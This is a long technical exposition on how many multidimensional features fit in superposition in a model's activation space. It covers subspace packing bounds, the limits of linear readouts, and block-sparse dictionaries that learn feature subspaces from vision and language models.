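At d = 4096, the width of Mistral 7B, with δ = 0.2 and b = 4, the expression dδ²/b² is about 10. The proof requires η = 1/24, and a random vector has about a 0.8% chance of exceeding this cosine with any given vector. If we choose vectors greedily, then after M choices at most 0.8% × M of all directions are too close to one already chosen, so we can continue until there are about 130. That is enough for 32 four-dimensional subspaces, whereas 1,024 fit with no overlap. The theorem is about very large widths, and this argument gives no useful guarantee at d = 4096.

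### An upper bound from Alon's theorem

The theorem's upper bound has a different exponent from the last line of its proof. The theorem allows at most e^(C₂(d − bδ log(1/δ))) subspaces, while the proof ends with e^(C(d − b)δ² log(1/δ)). Without the constants C₂ and C, the exponents in our example are 4,095 and 263. The theorem's exponent hardly depends on δ, so it is probably a misprint.

The proof itself relies on a theorem about nearly orthogonal vectors that Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, presents together with several applications. If n unit vectors have pairwise cosines of at most δ, with δ between 1/√n and ½, then

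d ≥ c log n / (δ² log(1/δ))

for some constant c. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) restates this as a limit on the number of vectors, which is at most exponential in dδ² log(1/δ).

Alon's proof extends the Welch bound. The table of all inner products has ones on its diagonal and entries of at most δ elsewhere, and its rank is at most d. A trace argument like the one for the overlap floor shows that

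rank ≥ n/(1 + (n − 1)δ²).

When δ is below 1/√d, this limits n. For larger δ, Alon raises every entry of the table to the power p. Entries equal to 1 stay the same and the others shrink to at most δᵖ, while the rank grows to at most the number of ways to choose p items from d types with repetition. Applying the trace argument to the new table gives a limit for larger δ. At width 4096, the original table works for δ below 0.0156, and squaring the entries extends this to 0.0186. For δ = 0.2, p has to be about 467, and the limit is about e^1500. Alon notes that Chebyshev polynomials do better than plain powers, and they lower the limit to about e^520.

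Engels and colleagues use this theorem twice. They first say that each b-dimensional subspace contains e^(Cbδ² log(1/δ)) nearly orthogonal vectors. They then pool these vectors over all N subspaces and note that the total can't exceed e^(Cdδ² log(1/δ)). Dividing the second number by the first gives their bound on N. The second use is correct, but the first treats an upper limit as a guarantee that the vectors exist. Choosing vectors at random guarantees a number exponential in bδ², without the logarithm. According to Alon, the main open problem is whether the logarithm can be removed from the upper limit when n is large enough. Even if the growth rates matched, the two constants could differ.

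There is a simpler bound that avoids this step. Every subspace has an orthonormal basis. Vectors from the same basis are orthogonal, and vectors from different subspaces have cosines of at most δ. The Nb basis vectors together are therefore a collection of nearly orthogonal vectors, so

N ≤ M(d, δ)/b,

where M(d, δ) is the largest possible number of such vectors. By Alon's theorem, N is then at most (1/b) × e^(C′dδ² log(1/δ)), with C′ = 1/c. For small features this is also the better divisor. With b = 4 and δ = 0.2, the number of vectors that Engels and colleagues assign to each subspace is 1.3 before constants, while a basis has four.

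For very small tolerances, the lower bound on the largest cosine gives a stronger limit than pooling. When δ is below √(b/d), which is 0.031 in our example, it implies that N ≤ d(1 − δ²)/(b − dδ²). At δ = 0.03, at most 13,049 four-dimensional subspaces fit. Exponentially many subspaces can fit only when δ is above √(b/d).

### Counting random subspaces

The gap between the two bounds comes mostly from the lower one, which the tensor construction already improves. King showed that this construction preserves the cosines between lines, so we can apply the count for lines to a space of width d/b. This gives an exponent proportional to dδ²/b instead of dδ²/b². In our example, the exponent is 41 before constants, and greedy selection yields roughly ten billion subspaces.

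Random subspaces do better still. The count that follows is a derivation made here from standard facts about random matrices.

If two random subspaces have bases U and V, and b is much smaller than d, the b² entries of UᵀV behave almost like independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/d. Their squares sum to b²/d on average, the expected overlap from the packing bounds. The largest singular value of UᵀV is typically near 2√(b/d), or 0.0625 in our example. *Spectral Discovery of Jointly Smooth Features for Multimodal Data* (2020) uses a more precise result for the case where b and d both grow. In that case, the squared largest cosine concentrates near sin²φ, where sin²(φ/2) = (b − ½)/(d − 1), which gives a cosine of 0.058 in our example.

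The largest singular value seldom rises far above this level. It exceeds 2√(b/d) by t or more with probability at most e^(−dt²/2). Setting t = δ − 2√(b/d) and choosing subspaces greedily, as with the vectors above, gives at least about

N = e^(d(δ − 2√(b/d))²/2),

provided that δ is greater than 2√(b/d). The table compares the methods at d = 4096, δ = 0.2 and b = 4. The last column includes the constants.

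| Method | Exponent before constants | Value | Number guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping nearly orthogonal vectors | dδ²/b² | 10 | about 30 |
| Tensoring lines | dδ²/b | 41 | about 10¹⁰ |
| Random subspaces | d(δ − 2√(b/d))² | 77 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Lines, for comparison | dδ² | 164 | about 3 × 10³⁷ |

The b² penalty therefore comes from the method of proof, which rules out any single large inner product, a fairly common event, to avoid the extremely rare case where all of them are large together. Grouping requires each of the b² inner products between two groups to stay below roughly δ/b, so that they add up to no more than δ even if they all reach this size with matching signs. For random vectors, a single inner product reaches δ/b with probability about e^(−dδ²/(2b²)). The probability that all b² of them reach it together is about the b²-th power of this, or e^(−dδ²/2), which does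 not depend on b.

### A check against Barg and Nogin

Coding theorists had studied almost the same problem two decades earlier. Barg and Nogin (2002), in *Bounds on Packings of Spheres in the Grassmann Manifold*, count subspaces whose pairwise chordal distance is at least some value Δ, when b is fixed and d grows. Their lower bound uses greedy selection. One can keep adding subspaces as long as the balls of radius Δ around those already chosen don't cover the whole space, so the number is at least the inverse of a ball's share of the volume. As Barg and Nogin, in *A Bound on Grassmannian Codes*, restate the result, the number of subspaces can grow at least as fast as

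e^(−db ln(Δ/√b)).

A minimum chordal distance limits the overlap, and we need a limit on the largest cosine. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains the necessary step. If the chordal distance exceeds √(b − δ²), the overlap is below δ², and so every cosine is below δ. With this distance, Barg and Nogin's exponent becomes

−(db/2) ln(1 − δ²/b),

which is always slightly more than dδ²/2. It comes to 82 for our four-dimensional subspaces and 84 for lines. In the limit of large width, the dimension of the features thus makes almost no difference to this bound, which agrees with the count for random subspaces, since 2√(b/d) tends to zero.

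At a width of 4096, the terms that vanish in the limit still matter. For random subspaces, d times the overlap behaves like a sum of b² = 16 squared normal variables. This sum exceeds dδ² = 164 with a probability of about e^(−60), so greedy selection gives about e^60, or 10²⁶, subspaces. This is well below the asymptotic estimate of e^82, but far above the 6 × 10¹⁶ from the simpler estimate in the table. Making features four-dimensional does reduce the number that fit at this width, but by much less than the theorem of Engels and colleagues implies.

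The upper bounds on chordal distance are less useful here. If no cosine exceeds δ, the squared chordal distance is at least b(1 − δ²). Barg and Nogin's improved upper bound then gives an exponent of −(db/2) ln(1 − δ), or 1,828. (*Bounds for codes in products of spaces, Grassmann and Stiefel manifolds* later tightened the general bounds again.) Pooling the basis vectors does much better. For lines, the bound that Barg and Nogin quote from earlier work has the exponent

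d[(1 + s) ln(1 + s) − s ln s], where s = ½(1/√(1 − δ²) − 1).

This exponent is 236 in our example, and dividing the count by four lowers it to 234. The largest number of four-dimensional subspaces therefore lies between e^60 and about e^234, ignoring lower-order terms in the upper bound.

### The incentive for small subspaces

Engels and colleagues suggest that if their lower bound is reasonably tight, training strongly favors fitting each feature into the smallest possible space. They say this may explain the compressed encodings other researchers had found in toy problems. They add that their proof assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the maximum dimension, so the effect would probably be less extreme in a real model.

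The condition fails because the lower bound is far from tight. At a tolerance of 0.2, at least 10²⁶ four-dimensional subspaces fit in width 4096, so a model would not run out of them. Replacing them with lines would raise the guaranteed count by a factor of about 10¹¹, but the extra room has no obvious use.

Feature dimension matters more at tighter tolerances. The number of subspaces is severely limited when cosines must stay below √(b/d), a threshold twice as high for four-dimensional features as for lines. Many subspaces can still fit at the threshold itself. At width 4096, mutually unbiased bases in 1,024 complex dimensions, tensored with a 2×2 identity, give 1,049,600 four-dimensional subspaces with no cosine above 1/32.

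Interference gives a more direct reason to keep features small. Suppose 50 features in random subspaces are active and their values are independent random unit vectors. The mean squared leak into one of them is 49b/d, so its typical length is 0.11 for lines and 0.22 for four-dimensional features. This length grows only with the square root of b, so the leak per coordinate stays the same. Dropping a coordinate that carries little information slightly reduces the noise in a feature's readout.

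This is a reason to drop unnecessary dimensions, but not to represent a feature in fewer dimensions than its values need. For example, storing the two coordinates of a weekday circle as separate one-dimensional features would still take up the same plane. The geometry therefore favours small subspaces only mildly, and the size of the features in trained models has to be measured.

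## Reading features with one linear map: worst case and typical case, 2026

Packing bounds compare subspaces two at a time, but a layer receives the sum of all the active features. At width 4096, at least 10²⁶ four-dimensional subspaces fit with no cosine above 0.2. If 64 of these features are active and their projections onto another feature's subspace point in the same direction, the projections could add up to 64 × 0.2 = 12.8 times the length of one feature. The greedy block-sparse decoder can remove features one after another, but a neuron in the next layer computes only one inner product with the stream. So we also need to know how many features can be active before a single linear map misreads them.

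### Representing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two assumptions that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum x = f₁w₁ + … + f_N w_N. They are linearly accessible if each feature also has a readout vector rᵢ for which rᵢ·x is close to fᵢ. The readout vector may differ from wᵢ.

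In a plane, the feature directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. A tied readout of the first feature returns f₁ + 0.8f₂. The vectors r₁ = (1, −4/3) and r₂ = (0, 5/3) return f₁ and f₂ exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. But both vectors have length 5/3, so they amplify noise in the stream.

When there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout is exact on every input. Garg and colleagues therefore require only that the error for every feature stay below ε on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. With a nonlinear decoder, a width of order k log(N/k) would be enough.

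### The width needed to cover every active set

Random directions with a tied readout give an upper bound on the width. If no two directions have a cosine above ε/k, the leaks from k active features add up to less than ε, whatever their signs. Garg and colleagues use vectors whose entries are randomly ±1/√d. A given pair exceeds ε/k with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k²)), and there are about N²/2 pairs, so a suitable set of directions exists once

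d > 4k² ln N / ε².

The number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the width, but increasing the number of active features requires much more width. At width 4096, with a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, this formula guarantees only four active features.

Untied readouts can't do fundamentally better. Garg and colleagues prove that every choice of directions and readout vectors needs a width of at least order

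(k²/log k) × log(N/k).

The proof uses the N×N matrix of products rᵢ·wⱼ. Its rank is at most d, its diagonal entries lie within ε of 1, and each off-diagonal entry is the amount one feature contributes to another's readout. It is enough to find a row with 2k off-diagonal entries above ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these entries have the same sign, so switching on k of the corresponding features shifts that row's readout by more than ε.

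Alon's rank bound, which also limits the number of nearly orthogonal vectors, shows that a table of low rank must have a large entry off the diagonal. That gives one large leak, but the proof needs 2k in the same row. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the bound separately to every group of r = N/(4k + 1) features. If the width is too small, each group contains a pair with a leak above ε/k. They then form a graph with a point for each feature and a line joining every such pair. Any r points have at least one line among them, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least N²/(2r) − N/2 lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in the table, so some row contains at least N/(2r) − ½ = 2k of them.

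The theorem requires the tolerance ε to exceed √5 × k^(3/2)/√N. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, that covers k up to 36. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to calculate how many active features a stream of width 4096 can handle.

### An explicit limit at width 4096

A cruder argument, derived here, does give a number. It starts from a theorem in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) that extends Welch's floor to untied readouts. If each readout vector is rescaled so that rᵢ·wᵢ = 1, the table has trace N and rank at most d, so its squared entries sum to at least N²/d. The squared diagonal entries sum to N, and subtracting them leaves at least N(N − d)/d for the squared leaks, the same average per pair as Welch's floor.

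The rescaling matters because shrinking a readout shrinks its signal and its leaks by the same factor. Borobia and colleagues take the three vectors at 120° and shrink their tied readouts by factors of 10, 20 and 20. No leak is then larger than 1/20, far below the floor of ½, but the largest leak relative to the signal is still ½.

Now suppose that a linear readout keeps the error below ε for every set of k active features. After rescaling, the absolute values of any k − 1 leaks in a row must add up to less than ε, because the active features can take whichever signs make the leaks agree. (Rescaling can't break this condition, since a signal read at the wrong strength has already used up part of the tolerance.) The k − 1 largest leaks then contribute less than ε² to the row's sum of squares, and every other leak is below ε/(k − 1). Comparing this with the floor gives

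d > (k − 1)² / (ε² + (1 + ε²)(k − 1)²/N),

or about (k − 1)²/ε² when N is large. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, no linear readout at width 4096 can cover every set of 34 active features.

Good packings come very close to this limit. *On Block Coherence of Frames* (Calderbank, Thompson and Xie, 2013) uses Kerdock frames, whose real version consists of mutually unbiased bases. At width 4096, the real version contains more than eight million lines, and no two have a cosine above 1/64. A tied readout then stays within 0.5 for every set of 31 features. The exact maximum for a million features is therefore 31, 32 or 33, so untying the readout can gain at most two features over this packing.

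The explicit limit doesn't grow with N, so it becomes weak when there are far more than d² features. Garg and colleagues' bound is better there because it includes log N.

### A bias and a ReLU

A neuron's bias and nonlinear function hardly change the limit. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either on or off, and require only that each neuron's output be positive exactly when its feature is on. If the nonlinear function is increasing, the linear readout must be higher on every input with the feature on than on any input with it off, so a threshold on the linear readout would also detect the feature.

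They show that such thresholds need a width of the same order, (k²/log k) log(N/k), when k is below √N. The argument again finds a row with many large leaks. If k positive leaks each exceed 1/k of the signal, their sum pushes an inactive feature's readout above its value when only that feature is active.

This is consistent with the example of three vectors at 120°, where a ReLU removes every false reading. Only one feature is active there, and thresholding the linear readout at zero would identify it equally well. The ReLU makes the values more accurate, but it doesn't change how the required width grows with k.

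The number of neurons in the next layer also limits how many accessible features it can read. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer has only as many linear readouts as neurons. With four neurons per stream dimension, a layer that reads a stream of width 4096 has 16,384 readouts, however many features it could read in principle.

### Crowded representations with separate readouts

Packing bounds apply to the representation directions, but a linear readout depends on the products between readout vectors and representation directions. Garg and colleagues show how far apart these two can be. Start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_N and two extra unit vectors, p and q. Then set

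wᵢ = cᵢ + λp and rᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

Every representation direction now has a component along p, and every readout vector has one along q. If p and q are orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ, which takes only two extra dimensions, rᵢ·wⱼ equals cᵢ·cⱼ, so the readouts have exactly the same interference as before. With λ = 3, any two representation directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's representation and readout vectors have a cosine of 0.1. The same construction works for subspaces if p and q are replaced with orthonormal bases of two b-dimensional subspaces.

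By itself, a packing bound on the representation subspaces therefore limits how many features a layer can read only when the readouts are tied. A good packing is still sufficient for linear reading, but it isn't necessary. For untied readouts, leaks between readouts and representations still have the same lower bound as before.

Capacity, as defined for a single feature, has the same weakness. For a given set of directions, Borobia and colleagues find the readout vector with the smallest total squared leak. It is S⁻¹wᵢ, rescaled to unit gain, and its total squared leak is

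1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ = wᵢ·S⁻¹wᵢ.

This hᵢ is the feature's allowance from the theory of toy models. For the tied readout, the corresponding total is 1/Cᵢ − 1, where Cᵢ is the capacity. If the cᵢ are evenly spread and λ = 3, crowding lowers each feature's capacity from about d/N to about 1.2/N but leaves its allowance near d/N. The capacities then add up to little more than 1, yet a linear map can read the features as well as before.

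This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of crowding. The vectors are √10 times as long, so the readouts amplify noise by that factor. With 25 features active at value 1, the shared component of the stream has length 75 and the rest has length about 5, so a small error along p in a readout vector would swamp the signal.

Garg and colleagues also prove that capping the vectors' lengths limits the crowding. If no representation or readout vector is longer than 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, a feature's two vectors have a cosine of at least 0.9, and two different representation directions have a cosine of at most 0.55. At a tolerance of 0.5, the second limit exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing. Garg and colleagues suggest that the distinction between representation and readout explains why the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder often have different vectors for the same feature. One can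 be the readout and the other the representation, so the feature need not have a single true direction.

### Total error against largest error

Linear readouts look very poor when judged by total squared error. For uncorrelated features of variance σ² in a tight frame, the total is σ²N(N − d)/d with the tied readout and σ²(N − d) with the best linear one. Shi and colleagues show that these totals are also lower bounds for any other arrangement of unit vectors. The second bound follows from rank, because the best rank-d approximation of the N×N identity matrix has squared error N − d. Any set of directions that spans the stream attains this bound with its best readout, so the arrangement of the features within the stream doesn't affect the total error when the readout can be chosen freely.

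Suppose 26 of a million features are active at width 4096, each with a value of ±1. If the feature directions form a tight frame, the tied readout has a total squared error of about 6,300, compared with 26 for setting every estimate to zero and 25.9 for the best linear readout. The tied readout's total is large because it adds up a million small errors, and its estimate of a single feature is typically off by only √(26/4096) ≈ 0.08.

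The best linear readout is again just the tied readout, scaled down here to 0.4% of its size. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the tied readout instead usually removes all the small errors.

### One active set at a time

Since leaks with unrelated signs typically add up to √k times a single leak, not k times, the width needed for a typical input grows with k instead of k². Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee for random directions and a tied readout. Fix a set of k active features and draw all the directions independently and uniformly. With probability at least 1 − p, every readout error stays below ε if

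d ≥ 2k ln(2N/p) / ε².

The leak into one feature is a sum of independent terms fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), each symmetric around zero with variance at most 1/d. Vompa bounds all the even moments of wᵢ·wⱼ by those of a normal variable, so the sum exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Summing this bound over the N features gives the result.

For d = 4096, a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is

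k ≤ 4096 × 0.25 / (2 × ln(2 × 10⁸)) ≈ 26.8,

so the theorem guarantees 26 active features. For the same kind of directions, the worst-case calculation gave four. But 26 is fewer than the 31 that the Kerdock packing guarantees for every active set. Typical-case reasoning helps a random dictionary a great deal, whereas at this size an excellent packing doesn't need it.

The guarantee is somewhat conservative. Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, with widths from 64 to 512 and up to 24 active features. When failures were rare, their frequency was close to that given by a normal approximation. For the example at width 4096, this approximation gives about 31 active features instead of 26.

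Nearly all the risk comes from inactive features because there are so many of them. With 26 active features, Vompa's bound allows a 0.6% chance that some inactive feature reads above 0.5 in absolute value, but less than one chance in ten million that an active one is off by that much. For features that are either 0 or 1, raising the detection threshold to 0.6 in the same inequalities therefore increases the guaranteed number of active features from 26 to 38.

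Vompa reserves a fraction α of the tolerance ε for noise, which multiplies the permitted k by (1 − α)². Reserving half the tolerance lowers the guarantee from 26 features to six. Vompa notes that this split is pessimistic, because the variances of independent noise and interference add and the two seldom reach their limits together.

The theorem fixes the active set before drawing the directions, but a trained network has fixed directions and receives many inputs. A random dictionary still fails on at most 1% of active sets on average, so at least nine out of ten dictionaries fail on no more than 10% of them. These bounds don't identify which sets fail. Text activates related features together, and if training has given those features similar directions, the sets that matter most could be among those that fail.

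Both growth rates were already known in hyperdimensional computing, which represents symbols by long random vectors and a set of symbols by their sum. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) analyzes a test that decides whether a symbol belongs to the set by comparing an inner product with a threshold. It shows that a width of order k² log N is enough for all sets of k symbols at once, and that order k log N is enough for a given set. Vompa extends the second result to arbitrary bounded values and to noise.

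### From lines to subspaces

Both the worst case and the typical case carry over to b-dimensional features. The calculations in this part are derived here unless a source is cited. We assume that every active value has length at most 1, and we measure the readout error as the length of Uᵢᵀx − zᵢ.

In the worst case, the leaks into a subspace have a total length of at most kδ, so a tied readout is safe if δ is below ε/k. By the earlier count of random subspaces, N of them can have a largest cosine of no more than about 2(√b + √(ln N))/√d. A sufficient width is therefore

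4k²(√b + √(ln N))²/ε²,

which is of order k²(b + log N)/ε².

The term with b is unavoidable, because any linear readout, tied or untied, needs a width of about b(k − 1)²/ε² when N is large. This follows from the argument behind the explicit limit, with b×b blocks in place of single entries.

Careful packing is more worthwhile when log N is the larger term in the sum b + log N. Calderbank and colleagues prove that if b grows in proportion to d, and N grows no faster than a power of d, the largest cosine between random subspaces is at most about 2.3 times the floor. For a million three-dimensional features at width 4096, the factor is nearly 5 because log N is much larger than b.

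For a typical input with k active unit vectors in random subspaces, the total leak into an inactive subspace is about √(kb/d), or 0.22 for the earlier example of 64 active three-dimensional features at width 4096. At the packing floor, where δ ≈ 0.027, the same 64 leaks could add up to 64 × 0.027 ≈ 1.7 if they all pointed the same way, which is √64 = 8 times the typical leak. For a million random subspaces, whose worst pair has a cosine of about 0.13, the worst-case bound rises to more than 8.

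With 64 features active, an inactive feature's readout typically has length 0.22, but the longest of a million such readouts is around 0.69, and a threshold has to hold for all of them at once. The squared length of each readout behaves like k/d times a chi-squared variable with b degrees of freedom. Keeping all of them below 0.5 with 99% probability limits k to about 25 for three-dimensional features. Raising that limit to 64 would take a width of about 10,300, while covering every set of 64 takes at least 46,000.

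The table compares the number of active features for a million features at width 4096 and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Feature dimension b | Random subspaces, given active set, 99% (estimate) | Known packing, every active set | Upper limit for any linear readout, every active set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 33 |
| 2 | 27 | 22 | 23 |
| 4 | 23 | 15 | 17 |

The packings in the table are the Kerdock lines and the subspaces built from mutually unbiased bases. Going from lines to four-dimensional features halves the worst-case number but reduces the typical-case number by only a quarter. In the typical case, the required width is of order k(b + log N)/ε², and log N is still larger than b.

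The estimates for random subspaces have a classical counterpart that doesn't require random directions. In *Group Model Selection Using Marginal Correlations*, Bajwa and Mixon (2012) compute every subspace's tied readout and select the k longest. Their theorem applies to any fixed collection of subspaces in which the largest cosine is small and the leaks into each subspace nearly cancel when averaged over all the others. For all but a fraction of about 7/N of the active sets, the method finds every feature whose length exceeds a noise level proportional to δ√(log N) times the combined length of all the active features. The total number of active dimensions, kb, can grow in proportion to d.

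This is closer to a trained network, where the subspaces are fixed and the inputs vary. But the constants are so large that, for a million three-dimensional features, even a packing at the floor passes the first test only at widths above about 700,000.

Experiments at small widths are more encouraging. When Calderbank and colleagues applied this selection method to 2,048 planes in 128 dimensions, it missed fewer active features with planes from a Kerdock frame than with random planes. The packing therefore affects the accuracy of linear readouts in practice, at least when k is large enough for errors to occur.

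### Linear reading in trained models

The limits above apply to a network only if it reads its features linearly. Some evidence suggests that linear reading would lose a lot of information when superposition is heavy. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues gave linear probes access to the true feature values and tested them on new combinations of features. With 10,000 features, the probes' correlation score was below 0.1. A sparse-optimisation decoder given the true directions scored at least 0.83 at every size tested, so the activations still contained the features that the linear probes read poorly.

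*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) proposes a way to predict a language model's errors on prompts that combine several concepts. If the model reads features linearly, the errors should depend on the interference among the features active on the prompt. If it uses a nonlinear sparse decoder, the errors should depend on the total overlap within a wider set of relevant features.

A transformer may fall between the two. Each neuron reads the stream through one linear map, but later layers can correct what earlier ones wrote. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding, in which each step removes some of the remaining interference. We don't know whether language models do this, and Vompa calls the connection between linear accessibility and the internal workings of language models speculative.

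## Learned dictionaries of subspaces and the dimension of real features

The bounds relate four numbers, but for a trained network we know only the width d. Researchers have to estimate the dimension b of the features, their number N and the number k active at once from activations, usually by training a dictionary. In the sparse autoencoders that found the weekday circles in 2024, every dictionary entry is a single direction. Since 2026 several groups have trained dictionaries whose entries are subspaces.

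### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues call their version a block-sparse featurizer. It assumes the same sum as block-sparse recovery, with a few active blocks out of N, but it has to learn the subspaces as well as find the active ones. The variant closest to the packing problem is the Grassmannian featurizer, in which the columns of every basis Uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. It processes an activation x in three steps:

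1. Compute the tied readout Uᵢᵀx of every block.
2. Keep the k longest readouts and set the others to zero.
3. Map each remaining readout back into its subspace, add up the results, and multiply by a learned number γ that is the same for all blocks.

Training adjusts the subspaces to bring this reconstruction closer to x. The updates gradually tilt the columns of a block towards each other, so every 20 steps the training code makes them orthonormal again.

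The first two steps are the selection rule that Bajwa and Mixon analysed in 2012. Unlike the greedy decoder, the featurizer never refits the values by least squares, so interference between the selected blocks stays in the result. It selects blocks only by the length of their readouts, because the basis inside a subspace is arbitrary and rotating it must not change which blocks are active. The featurizer has no ReLU, because a ReLU would allow only non-negative coordinates and so restrict each subspace to a cone.

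Fel and colleagues also tested two looser variants. The vanilla featurizer learns a separate, untied linear map for the readouts. The group lasso featurizer shortens every readout by a learned amount and drops those that reach zero, so the number of active blocks varies by input.

### A test with known subspaces

Fel and colleagues generated activations from 128 features in 128 dimensions to test whether such a dictionary finds the right subspaces. Half of the features are line segments, and the rest are circles, disks, spheres, helices and other curved shapes, each in a randomly oriented subspace of two or three dimensions. Together the features need about 240 dimensions, so they have to overlap. Each activation is the sum of four features.

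Fel and colleagues matched each feature to one block and measured R², the share of the feature's variance that the block reproduces. The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though a d-dimensional feature could be matched to the d autoencoder directions that fit it best. A decoder given the active subspaces reached 0.99.

Some of the gap between the featurizers' scores and 0.99 probably comes from interference. Even with exactly the right subspaces, a tied readout picks up interference from the other three active features, with a mean square of 3b/d times the feature's own variance. That is 2% for a line and 7% for a three-dimensional feature, which would give an average R² of about 0.96.

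The test is also much easier than the settings Fel and colleagues use on a real network, where up to 64 of 32,768 blocks are active at width 768. If these blocks were random three-dimensional subspaces and every active feature had length 1, then with 64 active features an inactive block would have a typical readout of length 0.5, and about 240 inactive blocks would exceed 1. Selecting the 64 longest readouts would therefore often pick the wrong blocks. With 32 active features, only about one inactive block would exceed 1. In the toy test, the chance that any given inactive block exceeds 1 is about one in two million. The high scores therefore show that the method works when few features are active for the width, but they are weaker evidence about denser settings.

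### How many dimensions a block uses

In a real network there are no known features to compare with. Better reconstruction can't settle the block dimension either, because it improves whenever N, k or b grows. Fel and colleagues therefore ask which dictionary describes an activation in the fewest bits. The description length has four parts:

- which k of the N blocks are active,
- the coordinates within those blocks,
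- whatever the blocks leave unexplained, down to a tolerated error,
- a share of the dictionary itself, spread over all the activations it describes.

Blocks save the most bits on the first part. Naming 32 active blocks out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits. If the blocks are three-dimensional, naming their 96 directions one by one out of 98,304 takes about 1,094 bits. The same saving appears in the recovery theorems, because there too a decoder has to identify each block only once.

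Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on the final layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer whose stream has width 768. They set the tolerated error at 20% of the variance, because image classification and segmentation worked about as well on activations coarsened by that much. Depth estimation needed an error of at most 10%. For the Grassmannian variant, the description was shortest with b between 2 and 4, and blocks beat single directions at every N and k they tried. The best b fell as the dictionary grew.

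For the vanilla variant, the best b was 1, 2 or 3, so in some settings no larger b did better than single directions. The minima are shallow and the grid of settings is coarse, and Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular value of b.

Their other measurement, the stable rank, estimates how much of a block the data fill. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Fel and colleagues apply it to the covariance matrix of a block's coordinates, whose singular values are the variances along the block's main axes. Equal variances in three directions give a stable rank of 3, while variances of 1, ½ and ½ give 1.5. In DINOv3 the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when each block had 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse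 Featurizers*, find this unsurprising, since images are projections of three-dimensional scenes.

But 3 is a low estimate of the number of dimensions in use, because the stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances and gives those directions more weight. It was about 10 for the Grassmannian and vanilla blocks with 16 dimensions.

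Such measures differ considerably for one of their own blocks. This 16-dimensional block in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responds to curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through 360°, the block's contribution goes around a loop once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A control with noise of matched strength left the second and third planes nearly empty, so the extra loops come from the network. If each loop is a circle, holding 89% of the variance takes six dimensions, but the stable rank is only about 2.3.

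In the packing bounds, b is the number of dimensions a readout has to use, including the weak ones. At width 768, raising b from 3 to 10 increases the limiting cosine floor from 0.063 to 0.114. The evidence from DINOv3 therefore supports "a few dimensions, mostly", but doesn't determine which value of b to use in the formula.

### One feature in two blocks

A block's rank tells us the dimension of a feature only if the block contains exactly one whole feature. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found that this condition often fails even in the toy setting. They trained Grassmannian featurizers on the same kind of data, with 128 features in 128 dimensions and four active at a time. The dictionary had 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept the four longest readouts, a setup that should have been close to ideal.

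The average R² was 0.77, against 0.36 for a sparse autoencoder with as many parameters. Grouping the autoencoder's directions after training raised its R² to as much as 0.65. The 0.77 is well below the scores Fel and colleagues report, but those come from the best configuration in a sweep. Most features needed one block to reach an R² of 0.8, some needed two, and the rest did not reach it even with eight. Which features split across blocks depended partly on the random seed, and over ten seeds every feature fitted into a single block at least once.

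Changing the size of the dictionary didn't stop features from splitting, either with 128 blocks (one per feature) or with 512. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse, and when the limit rose from four to eight, every feature split.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that ended up sharing a feature. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the feature around the third pass through the data. Their overlap rose to about 0.3 and then fell until the two subspaces were almost orthogonal, each holding a different part of the feature's variation. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand the process, but they suggest that each block learns from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces whatever sets it apart from the other. Once the blocks cover different directions, removing either would increase the error.

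They describe the peak of 0.3 as twice the random baseline, which implies a baseline of 0.15. But the expected overlap of two random three-dimensional subspaces in 128 dimensions is b²/d = 9/128 ≈ 0.07, so the peak is more than four times the expected value. Perhaps their baseline is an average over random pairs of trained blocks, which can exceed b²/d if the blocks are concentrated in part of the space. Even at the peak, the blocks were far from identical, which would give an overlap of 3.

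This makes a small overlap harder to interpret. Two orthogonal blocks are perfectly separated by any packing measure, but here they are halves of one feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that single directions spanning one feature's subspace may also be nearly orthogonal, so the angles between them don't show that they belong together. It recommends looking at which directions are active on the same inputs.

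Jerpelea and Ananthram use the temporary rise in overlap to prevent splits. Their selection rule goes through the blocks from the longest readout to the shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. If two blocks later overlap strongly, the one that has been chosen more often keeps the feature permanently. On data with correlated features, this method raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90.

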